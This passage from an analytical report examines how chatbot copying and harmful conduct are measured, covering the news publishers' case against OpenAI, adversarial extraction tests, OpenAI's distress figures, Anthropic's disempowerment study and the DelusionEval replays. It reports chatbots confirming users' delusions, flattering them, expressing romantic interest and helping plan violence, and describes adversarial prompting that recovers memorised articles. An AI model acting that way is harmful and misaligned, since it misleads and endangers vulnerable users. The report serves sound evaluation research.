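The publishers could not have calculated a rate from keyword matches alone, because they would also have needed the number of conversations searched. OpenAI could have told them it had searched 20 million, but they could not have checked whether the search had missed anything or whether those conversations were a fair sample.

The conversations without copied passages also matter because they show how often people ask for an article's text, which is a more useful denominator than all conversations. Suppose an expert finds 24 copied passages in 20 million conversations, each in response to a separate request for an article's text. If 200 conversations contain such a request, ChatGPT complied 12% of the time, and copying is rare because few people ask for it. If 20,000 do, ChatGPT complied 0.12% of the time, and copying is rare because it nearly always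 refuses or fails to supply the text. Only someone with the conversations that lack copied passages can tell which is true, and neither side has published a count of these requests.

Judge Wang also had a legal reason. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Conversations that contain no copied sentences can still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news.

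She and the Times also pointed to *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case brought by music publishers in which Anthropic agreed to produce five million prompts and responses without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI objects that another company's choice sets no precedent. Anthropic's sample consists of prompt–response pairs rather than whole conversations, so rates from the two samples can't be compared directly.

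### Twenty-four matches in 20 million chats

The results became public in September 2026, when OpenAI asked the court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim "regurgitation", the parties' word for reproducing the original text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the figure in an October 23 brief.

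OpenAI also gives the rates that the publishers' experts found. The last column below converts each rate into matches per 20 million conversations.

| Whose expert | Rate, according to OpenAI | Matches per 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
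| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The last rate implies 0.4 of a match, which is impossible, so at least that rate must have a different denominator. The experts may have included older conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. Two matches in 88 million would give the Intercept's rate, and seven would give the Center's. OpenAI had called most of those older logs unrepresentative, so the five rates don't all measure the same thing.

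The agreement between the first two rows is more convincing, because opposing experts produced nearly the same figure. OpenAI's figure is 24 matches per 20 million, and allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be about 15 to 36. The publishers' expert had predicted a rate 8 to 50 times higher than the result, although that prediction may have covered more than verbatim copying.

A rate of 1.2 per million is tiny for any one user, but it would mean about 12,000 copied passages in every 10 billion conversations. The publishers say OpenAI has stored tens of billions.

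### What the experts' own prompts produced

OpenAI's expert also ran two tests. In one, he asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 responses. In the other, he used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet. After more than 9,400 attempts, he had recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. He could have recovered a sentence or so from every article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the rest.

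The first test is good evidence that ordinary questions about old articles rarely lead a chatbot to reproduce their text. But 710 articles are a small sample of the 10.8 million at issue, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Although the test found no failures among the 710, such prompts could still expose 0.4% of the articles at issue, or about 45,000.

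By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, used models that the public can't get, and chose settings available only through the API. They extracted some text from less than 2.6% of the articles that the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sued over, and on average they got less than 4.4% of each affected article.

OpenAI presents this as a failure, and for a single article it mostly is, since 4.4% of a 1,000-word story is 44 words. But the Times alone asserts claims over about 6 million articles, and 2.6% of them would be about 157,000. The average also doesn't show whether any articles came out nearly whole, and a court would care most about those.

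The test percentages can't be compared with the rate in the logs, because 2.6% is a share of articles, 4.4% is a share of an article's words, and 0.00012% is a share of conversations. Some of the tests also ran on models without ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Microsoft's 59,545 matches and its own 24

Microsoft's figures come from 8.2 million Copilot conversations. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, a trade article drafted with AI and edited by Abu-Fadel (2026), reports that 24 Copilot responses contained at least 30 words matching one of 212 books in the authors' cases. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* also describes them as book passages. These 24 responses are therefore not the subset of news matches that passed a stricter threshold, and they are unrelated to OpenAI's 24 news passages from ChatGPT.

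Microsoft says the news publishers' expert found 59,545 conversations with at least 16 words in common with the publishers' content. Another expert found 51 cases of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting.

| Chatbot | Material | What counts as a match | Matches | Share of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | News | Verbatim; minimum length not stated | 24 of 20 million | 0.00012% |
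| Copilot | News | At least 16 words in common | 59,545 of 8.2 million | 0.73% |
| Copilot | Books | At least 30 matching words | 24 of 8.2 million | 0.00029% |

Copilot's news rate is about 6,000 times ChatGPT's, but this doesn't mean that Copilot copies more. Microsoft says the Copilot conversations were selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites, while the ChatGPT sample was meant to represent all consumer conversations. If the 8.2 million Copilot conversations came from a billion and the rest contained no matches, Copilot's overall rate would be 0.006%.

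The source of the text also differs. The 59,545 matches are with articles used for "grounding", meaning the chatbot retrieved them from the web to answer the question. A model can easily quote an article it has retrieved, whereas the examples in Exhibit J came from what GPT-4 had memorised in training. Selecting conversations that mention a website probably finds a lot of grounded copying and may miss memorised text that appears without a source.

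Microsoft argues that the selection helps its case because matches were uncommon even in the conversations most likely to contain them. That is fair for the books, though the conversations were selected for news. For news, about 1 conversation in 138 had a match, which is hard to call rare until someone has checked what the matches contain.

### How the length of a match changes the count

A 16-word match may be a sentence of original reporting, but it may also be a senator's statement, a standard description of a company, or text that the user pasted in for ChatGPT to correct. A short threshold counts many of these other matches, while a long one misses copying with small changes. If a chatbot copies a 59-word passage but changes the thirtieth word, the longest match is 29 words, and a 30-word threshold misses it.

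The ChatGPT results depend on the minimum match length. OpenAI gives 29 and 43 words as the longest verbatim matches, apparently from two different analyses. Under the 30-word rule that Microsoft reports for books, the analysis with a longest match of 29 words would have found no copying. Under a 44-word rule, neither analysis would have found any. OpenAI's summary of its expert's search doesn't give the minimum length for the 24 matches it counts, so readers can't tell from it how many matches a 16-word rule would have produced.

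It is also unclear whether the 16 words in the Copilot news figure had to be consecutive. If they didn't, the figure is almost no evidence of copying, since any two long texts on the same subject share 16 words.

Redaction also shortens matches. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. The publishers say the new version still hides some of their names and web addresses.

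If redaction hides each word independently with probability *r*, a passage of *k* words stays whole with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*.

| Words hidden | 16-word passage stays whole | 30-word passage | 43-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 74% | 65% |
| 5% | 44% | 21% | 11% |

Real redactions fall mostly on names and places rather than at random. News stories are full of both, so copied articles probably lose more words than recipes or computer code. A search program can reduce the damage by treating each redaction as a blank that matches anything.

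### The fight over deleted conversations

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, some of them after Judge Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. These include Temporary Chats and conversations that users deleted themselves. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs, which would have shown how people use the API, the kind of access that many of the tests used.

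The publishers' second complaint is that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. The share appears nearer 9%, based on the two amounts given in the motion, "over a million" and 731,402. According to the publishers, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, where copying from current articles is most likely.

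They also accuse OpenAI of concealing its ability to search conversations. The company had told the court that it had no tool for finding the publishers' content in a large set of them. The publishers had known about an internal OpenAI programme called Project Giraffe since at least February 2025. But they say it was only established in April 2026, when an OpenAI witness was deposed for a second time, that the company could already search such data and that the programme had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. If so, there may have been no technical need to accept only 20 million.

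Moreno (2026) reports for Law360 that OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company calls the outlets' sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI has long argued that preserving deleted chats would override its users' decisions. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by late October 2026.

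Whoever is right about OpenAI's conduct, the effect on the estimate depends on how different the missing conversations were. If they make up a share *d* of the total, and copying was *R* times as common in them as in the rest, then

true rate = measured rate × (1 − *d* + *dR*).

The table applies this to the replaced conversations, using the publishers' 10% for *d*, and adds a guess about redaction. It assumes that the replacements resemble the rest of the sample.

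| Assumption | Copied passages per 20 million | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count is right | 24 | 0.00012% |
| Copying was 10 times as common in the lost conversations | 46 | 0.00023% |
| Copying was 100 times as common in them | 262 | 0.0013% |
| Redaction hid four in five matches | 120 | 0.0006% |
| 10 times as common, and redaction hid four in five | 228 | 0.0011% |

Only extreme assumptions bring the rate up to even the bottom of the range that the publishers' expert predicted in 2025, and the highest rate in the table is about 1 conversation in 76,000. The replaced tenth is therefore a weak reason to think that verbatim copying is common. The conversations that were never available for sampling are a bigger unknown, because the public version of the motion blacks out their number. Someone using ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well choose a Temporary Chat.

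The publishers also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles. A judge can impose such a finding as a penalty for destroying evidence, but it would not be an estimate of how often copying happened. The publishers also want to keep using the sample to show how ChatGPT works, but want OpenAI barred from citing it as representative.

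### What the two measurements can settle in court

Neither the prompts nor the logs measure the copying OpenAI did when it trained its models. The publishers' request for a partial judgment concerns only training, and whether OpenAI could lawfully use the articles at all. Even if users rarely see the text, Exhibit J helps to show that a model had learned particular articles, since GPT-4 could hardly have continued them at length otherwise.

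The outputs are more directly relevant to whether ChatGPT harms the market for the articles. OpenAI relies on the Google Books case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to show searchable snippets of books even though the authors' researchers had recovered about 16% of a book from them. OpenAI argues that the 4.4% extracted from its models is far less. The logs support that argument better than the tests do, because a 43-word match that turns up about once in a million conversations can't replace a subscription.

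However, the Times's main complaint is broader than verbatim copying. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the newspaper argues in its own motion that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work to build commercial substitutes for it. A chatbot's summary of an article in new words may fully satisfy a reader without matching the original at any threshold. OpenAI answers that nobody owns facts, and Judge Stein has already ruled that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI also cites an economist's study of individual users, which found no drop in their visits to the publishers' sites after they adopted ChatGPT. The publishers' experts dispute the study but, OpenAI says, have offered no empirical analysis of their own. Searching for copied sentences can't resolve that disagreement, but counting how many of the 20 million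 conversations asked for news, and examining what those users received, would at least show how much reading ChatGPT could have replaced.

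## Emotional distress and dependence in usage data and in hard test cases

Finding a distressed user requires a judgement about what someone meant, whereas a program can find a copied sentence by comparing two texts. A person who writes "I can't do this any more" may be talking about suicide or about a frustrating task at work. Grading the chatbot's reply requires a second judgement, and clinicians often disagree about it.

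### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported usage estimates and test scores for three subjects.

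| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Hard cases passed, August version | Hard cases passed, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The usage columns describe what users write, and the test columns describe how the model replies. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

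With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that could change materially, and because of rounding, 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The share over a whole year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

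OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The 92% result therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT mishandles 8% of real conversations with people who may be psychotic. The 8% is a share of test cases and the 0.01% is a share of all messages, so averaging them would be meaningless. Multiplying them gives 8 bad replies per million messages, which would be correct only if real conversations were as hard as the test.

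### How often users are in distress and how often the chatbot fails them

If a share *d* of messages show distress and the chatbot answers a share *b* of those badly, then bad answers to distressed users make up *d* × *b* of all responses. A low *d* is not evidence that the chatbot answers these users well.

OpenAI published *d* and the change in *b*, but not *b* itself. It estimates that its safeguards and the new model reduced the rate of responses that fell short on suicide and self-harm by 65%. That could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Since 500 of every million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, the first would leave about 18 bad responses per million messages and the second about 2.

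To estimate *b*, the share of distressed messages that the chatbot answers badly, a company needs one grader to find those messages and another to judge the replies. The first grader's false positives make distress look more common and the chatbot look better. Suppose 500 of a million messages show real distress. The first grader catches 400 of them and also flags 500 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of only 0.05%. The grader's total of 900 is nearly twice the true number. If the chatbot answered 40 of the 400 badly and all the harmless messages well, its failure rate appears to be 4.4% instead of 10%.

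The 100 messages that the grader missed are probably subtle ones that the chatbot may misread too. If the chatbot answered half of them badly, the true failure rate would be 18%. Checking the flagged messages by hand, as clinicians did for the mental-health chatbot Ash, removes false positives but does not find the missed cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, but does not say whether it corrected its published shares for those false positives.

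Later OpenAI figures mostly measure bad responses, so dividing them by the 2025 estimates of distress doesn't give a reliable failure rate. In GPT-5.4's real conversations in March 2026, Williams and colleagues' graders flagged 32 of every 100,000 replies for encouraging emotional reliance. The October 2025 estimate was that 30 of every 100,000 messages showed heightened attachment. If both figures covered the same situations, ChatGPT would be failing nearly every time, which is hard to believe when an earlier version passed 97% of hard cases. More likely, a reply can encourage reliance in a user who has shown no sign of it. The graders and models had also changed between the two estimates. The same problem affects the GPT-5.6 system card, which forecasts disallowed mental-health responses in 0.02% of replies, twice the 2025 share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

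OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and red teaming, including severe cases where the danger lies in the context and not in an explicit request. This result covers only hard cases, so it does not provide *b* for ordinary users either.

### How much ChatGPT improved

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways, and the table gives the reduction in bad responses for each. The first column can be calculated from the pass rates above.

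| Subject | Hard cases, automated grader | Real traffic | Hard cases, graded by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Much of the August version's poor score therefore results from that selection, as it does with Challenging Prompts. In both subjects, the reduction is larger on the test than in real traffic.

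The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they compare the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. They also come from human judgements of more than 1,800 responses, and the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. How much this exceeds chance depends on how many responses they found undesirable. Two clinicians labelling at random would agree 68% of the time if each called 20% of the responses undesirable, and 50% of the time if each called half of them undesirable. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" but does not give the share of responses that clinicians found undesirable.

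Disagreement of this size can't explain a jump in pass rate from 27% to 92%, but it makes a difference between 91% and 92% meaningless. It also limits how well anyone can validate an automated grader, because the labels used to check the grader are disputed.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied a broader problem, in which a chatbot gradually takes over a person's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell them the area is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above the nature they care about, or write a public comment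 for them that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower the person. They used Clio on 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small Claude model screened out 93% as irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the other 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Anthropic reports the rates in its summary of the study. Four of the seven scales appear here.

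| Scale | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
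| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or imminent danger | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

These rates mix the two quantities from the previous calculation. The vulnerability scale describes only the user, so it resembles *d*. The scale for beliefs mostly describes Claude's replies, so it is closer to a rate of bad responses. The other two scales depend heavily on what the user asks for, so a better-behaved model might barely change them.

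In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's theory that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and the user built further claims on each confirmation. In conversations about actions, users had Claude write entire exchanges with a romantic interest and sent the messages unchanged. Users mostly asked for this help and rarely objected to it.

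About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The severe rates depend on a grader that Sharma and colleagues could test only lightly. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and a rating within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because on a four-level scale, a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Because only one person labelled the conversations, the study also can't show how often people would disagree about the ratings.

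The rate of 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If Claude wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those errors alone could produce the whole figure. Among the errors visible in the results, a scale meant to find users who submitted to Claude as an authority also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

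### What users' ratings and single transcripts can't show

Users can rate Claude conversations thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. User approval is therefore a poor test of whether a conversation was good for someone.

Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have sent a message written by Claude and regretted it. That result is partly circular, because the grader often recognised such cases by the user's regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably. (The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.)

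Approval matters because companies use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues examined this using the 360 of 3,600 artificial prompts most likely to produce disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people would prefer, to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not much change the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. This suggests that training on such preferences would not remove the problem, but the experiment can't show how common the problem is because the prompts were selected to cause it.

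The study also looked for evidence that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. Sharma and colleagues say these figures are likely lower bounds, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

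False positives could also inflate the figures. The grader found the second figure's roughly 270 conversations among about 13,000 with at least moderate potential to distort actions. A false-positive rate of about 2% in that group could account for all 270. The researchers had checked this grader on only a handful of real examples, so the figures may not be lower bounds.

Even a perfect grader would be limited by seeing only one conversation at a time. If a woman asks Claude every evening whether her husband is manipulating her, each conversation might be mild on its own. If she leaves him, the transcripts can't show whether she is relieved a year later. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft argued for measuring risky behaviour instead of harm for similar reasons. Analysing 150 million conversations in the same way would not help. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, studies that follow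 users across conversations, and randomised trials.

### Replaying the conversations of 18 people

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) starts from chat logs shared with researchers by 18 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, such as delusional thinking. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and nearly 90% of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

The researchers defined 16 behaviours. Fourteen are linked to delusions or harm, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest, or helping a user plan violence. The other two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective. For each behaviour, software and then people selected up to 50 excerpts, each at most 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot showed that behaviour. This produced 589 different excerpts.

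As in OpenAI's deployment simulation, a tested model writes only the next reply. The next test uses the original transcript up to the user's following message, with the original chatbot's reply rather than the tested model's. GPT-5.1 scores each new reply from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour, and a cut-off determines whether the reply counts as showing it. The table gives the share of replies that showed each of three behaviours.

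| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 31% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 11% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 72% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 11% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Haiku expressed romantic interest less often than the much larger Claude Opus. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rarely endorsed delusions but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a single safety score would hide an important weakness.

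GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human labellers about 80% of the time in earlier validation. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. That is good enough to separate GPT-5.4 from Grok, but not to rank models that score a few points apart. Some of the behaviours are harmless in some contexts. For example, a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety received the top score for "positive affirmation", which counts as sycophancy.

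The romantic excerpts came from only six people, and the excerpts about discouraging violence came from four. The main differences between models kept the same direction when Moore and colleagues left out any one participant, but another 18 people might have had quite different conversations.

### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, but it showed the harmful behaviours much less often when the researchers ran it again. The rate fell from 86% to 50% across the four behaviours classed as delusional. Sycophancy fell from 62% to 36%, behaviours that present the chatbot as a friend or lover from 67% to 36%, and help with harm from 12% to 7%.

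Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. As with Challenging Prompts, this kind of selection captures replies that were bad by chance as well as dangerous situations. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in half its replies, independently each time. Researchers collect excerpts of ten replies each and keep the 10% of excerpts with the most endorsements. On average, about 77% of the replies in those excerpts endorse the delusion. If the researchers run the identical model again on the same excerpts, the rate returns to 50%.

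They also suggest that the replay lacked parts of the original product, which may have included hidden instructions, memories of other conversations and earlier messages that the excerpts omit. The rerun used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may differ from the versions these people used. About a quarter of the original replies came from unidentified models and 8% from GPT-5, so the comparison is not purely between versions of GPT-4o.

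The results for self-harm suggest that selection is not the only cause. The researchers had also selected excerpts in which the original chatbot discouraged self-harm, so selection alone should have lowered the rate of discouragement in the rerun, but it rose slightly, from 28% to 30%. The version they reran may have been more cautious than the one these users had, but with 40 excerpts from six people, chance could also explain the result.

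A random sample of excerpts from the same logs would help to separate the two explanations, because chance differences would average out. Any remaining gap between the GPT-4o replies and the rerun would come from the missing context, the model version or the other parts of the product.

### Consequences for replaying long, personal conversations

The parts of the product that a replay leaves out can bias its results in either direction. Memory may make a chatbot more likely to go along with a belief that a user has described for weeks. But ChatGPT has protections that a replay through the API may also leave out. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that the product may switch to a different model for individual messages on emotional topics. OpenAI has since worked on safety summaries for conversations about self-harm and harm to others, to help ChatGPT recognise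 risks that become clear only over time.

GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm also rose with conversation length, from 30% to 41% when 350 more messages from the original conversation preceded each excerpt. Only long conversations can supply that many messages, so some of the increase may reflect different users and situations. In a regression that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, each extra 100 messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional behaviours and 6 to the rate of relationship behaviours.

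The main test stops at 20 messages because Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories. The shared test therefore leaves out the conditions in which the model behaves worst. A company can replay longer histories internally, but its staff would find it just as hard to check them without reading intimate material.

As in OpenAI's replays, another model has already shaped the conversation. GPT-5.4's score therefore measures how well it handles a conversation that has gone wrong, which is useful to know when a company replaces the model behind an existing product. The score does not measure how often GPT-5.4's own conversations would go wrong.

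Before relying on such a test, a company could have its current model generate new replies in a random sample of long conversations, with the same memory and hidden instructions, and compare them with the replies users received. OpenAI's deployment simulation included a similar check, but mostly on ordinary conversations.

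## What outside researchers can measure without a company's logs

A company can compare its test results with its own traffic. Outside researchers rarely see that traffic unless a court orders access, as one did in the news publishers' case against OpenAI. Instead, they work with conversations that people have published or donated, with recruited users, and with output that a chatbot posts in public, each of which leaves out different users.

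### Published conversations

WildChat, which several of the studies above used in place of private logs, comes from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. The site recorded conversations before anyone knew how they would turn out, so a researcher can estimate how often something occurred on that site. But its users chose a free website over ChatGPT itself and knew that strangers might read what they wrote.

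The share of messages flagged as harmful depends heavily on which website the conversations come from. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the original WildChat study, in which OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from another free site. WildChat's rate was about twice as high even though both sites attracted volunteers. WildChat is therefore more useful as a source of conversation openings to replay, as in OpenAI's tests, than as a measure of how common such messages are.

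Yan and colleagues' ShareChat collection contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public with the "share" button. The researchers found links to these conversations through the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, so the collection includes only conversations whose links the Archive had recorded. The users didn't know that researchers would collect their conversations and had no reason to behave differently for a study, but they chose what to share after seeing how the conversation went.

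The table shows the share of chatbot replies and user messages that each of two automated filters flagged as toxic.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Replies, Detoxify | Replies, OpenAI's filter | User messages, OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
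| Claude | 946 | 6.4% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

Claude has the most toxic replies according to Detoxify, an open-source filter, but ranks third according to OpenAI's. There are only 946 Claude conversations, so a few long ones could account for much of the 6.4%. A toxic reply also doesn't necessarily violate policy, since a filter may flag a faithful translation of an insult.

Grok's replies look about twice as toxic as ChatGPT's under both filters, which makes the difference harder to dismiss. However, people may share Grok's replies for different reasons. Even if the two chatbots were equally toxic in ordinary use, the shared replies could still show 6.3% toxicity for Grok and 2.9% for ChatGPT. This would happen if Grok's users favoured toxic replies over harmless ones about 2.25 times as strongly as ChatGPT's users did when choosing what to share. That seems possible because Grok is built into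 X, a social network where outrageous answers attract attention. The collection periods also differ, with the Grok conversations starting in December 2024 and the ChatGPT ones in May 2023.

Self-selection can also hide problems. Yan and colleagues think it helps explain why ShareChat's users appear less toxic than WildChat's. Few people would publish a conversation about wanting to die. Shared links are a good source of realistic test prompts and unforeseen failures, but a poor basis for any claim about how often those failures occur.

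### Donated transcripts of companion chatbots

People may give researchers conversations they would never publish. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such donations to examine how the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI respond to vulnerable users.

They started with 553 transcripts and removed those with little beyond greetings and those in which the user was writing fiction or playing a character unconnected with their real identity. That left 145, with 47 of the 57 from Replika and 98 of the 496 from Character.AI.

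Filtering out fiction makes sense, because a character's despair is not necessarily a request for help from the user. But the filter removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts, so even for these donors, the results cover only a minority of their use of the platform. It may also have removed conversations in which users expressed real distress through a character.

A Gemini model then sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as asking for help or describing distress with no outside cause. It sorted each reply into one of seven, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question. Chu and colleagues estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain a chatbot's choices. Overall, the resulting probabilities predicted new conversations about as well as simple frequencies did,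 so a reader can treat them as frequencies.

When users described distress with no outside cause, such as constant anxiety, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Character.AI was 11 points more likely to affirm the feeling and leave it there, and 7 points more likely to agree with a user's belief. None of the three differences passed the study's stricter test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, and the sample was 45 Replika users and 47 Character.AI users. When users asked for help, both chatbots most often gave practical advice.

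The paper also covers GPT-4.1, but those conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 participants talked to the model every week for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere. The drop in follow-up questions was about 8 percentage points a week when the distress had no outside cause. Donated transcripts could hardly show such a trend, because most donors gave only one or two. The GPT-4.1 results don't describe ChatGPT, and Chu and colleagues warn that differences between the three datasets may not reflect differences between the products.

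The grader was weakest on the replies that matter most for safety, those in which the chatbot sets a boundary, challenges the user or suggests outside help. It found only 29% to 34% of the replies that two human annotators put in this category. Across all three datasets, it put 2.1% of replies in the category. Correcting for its precision and sensitivity with the earlier formula raises this to roughly 6%, if the error rates from the validation sample apply to the rest of the data.

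A study like this can estimate how a chatbot treats the donors when they are distressed, but not how many users are distressed. A third of the labelled user messages expressed some kind of vulnerability, but the donors chose which conversations to hand over, the researchers removed most of the fiction, and the GPT-4.1 conversations came from an experiment. The researchers also did not judge whether any individual reply was appropriate.

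### One application tested three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recruits users instead of collecting old conversations. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) puts the same application through red teaming, model testing and field testing. In model testing, evaluators send a fixed list of prompts. In field testing, people use the application for an ordinary task. ARIA is a rare attempt by an outside body to measure one product both under attack and in ordinary use.

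For the pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST used three scenarios with harmless stand-ins for serious risks:

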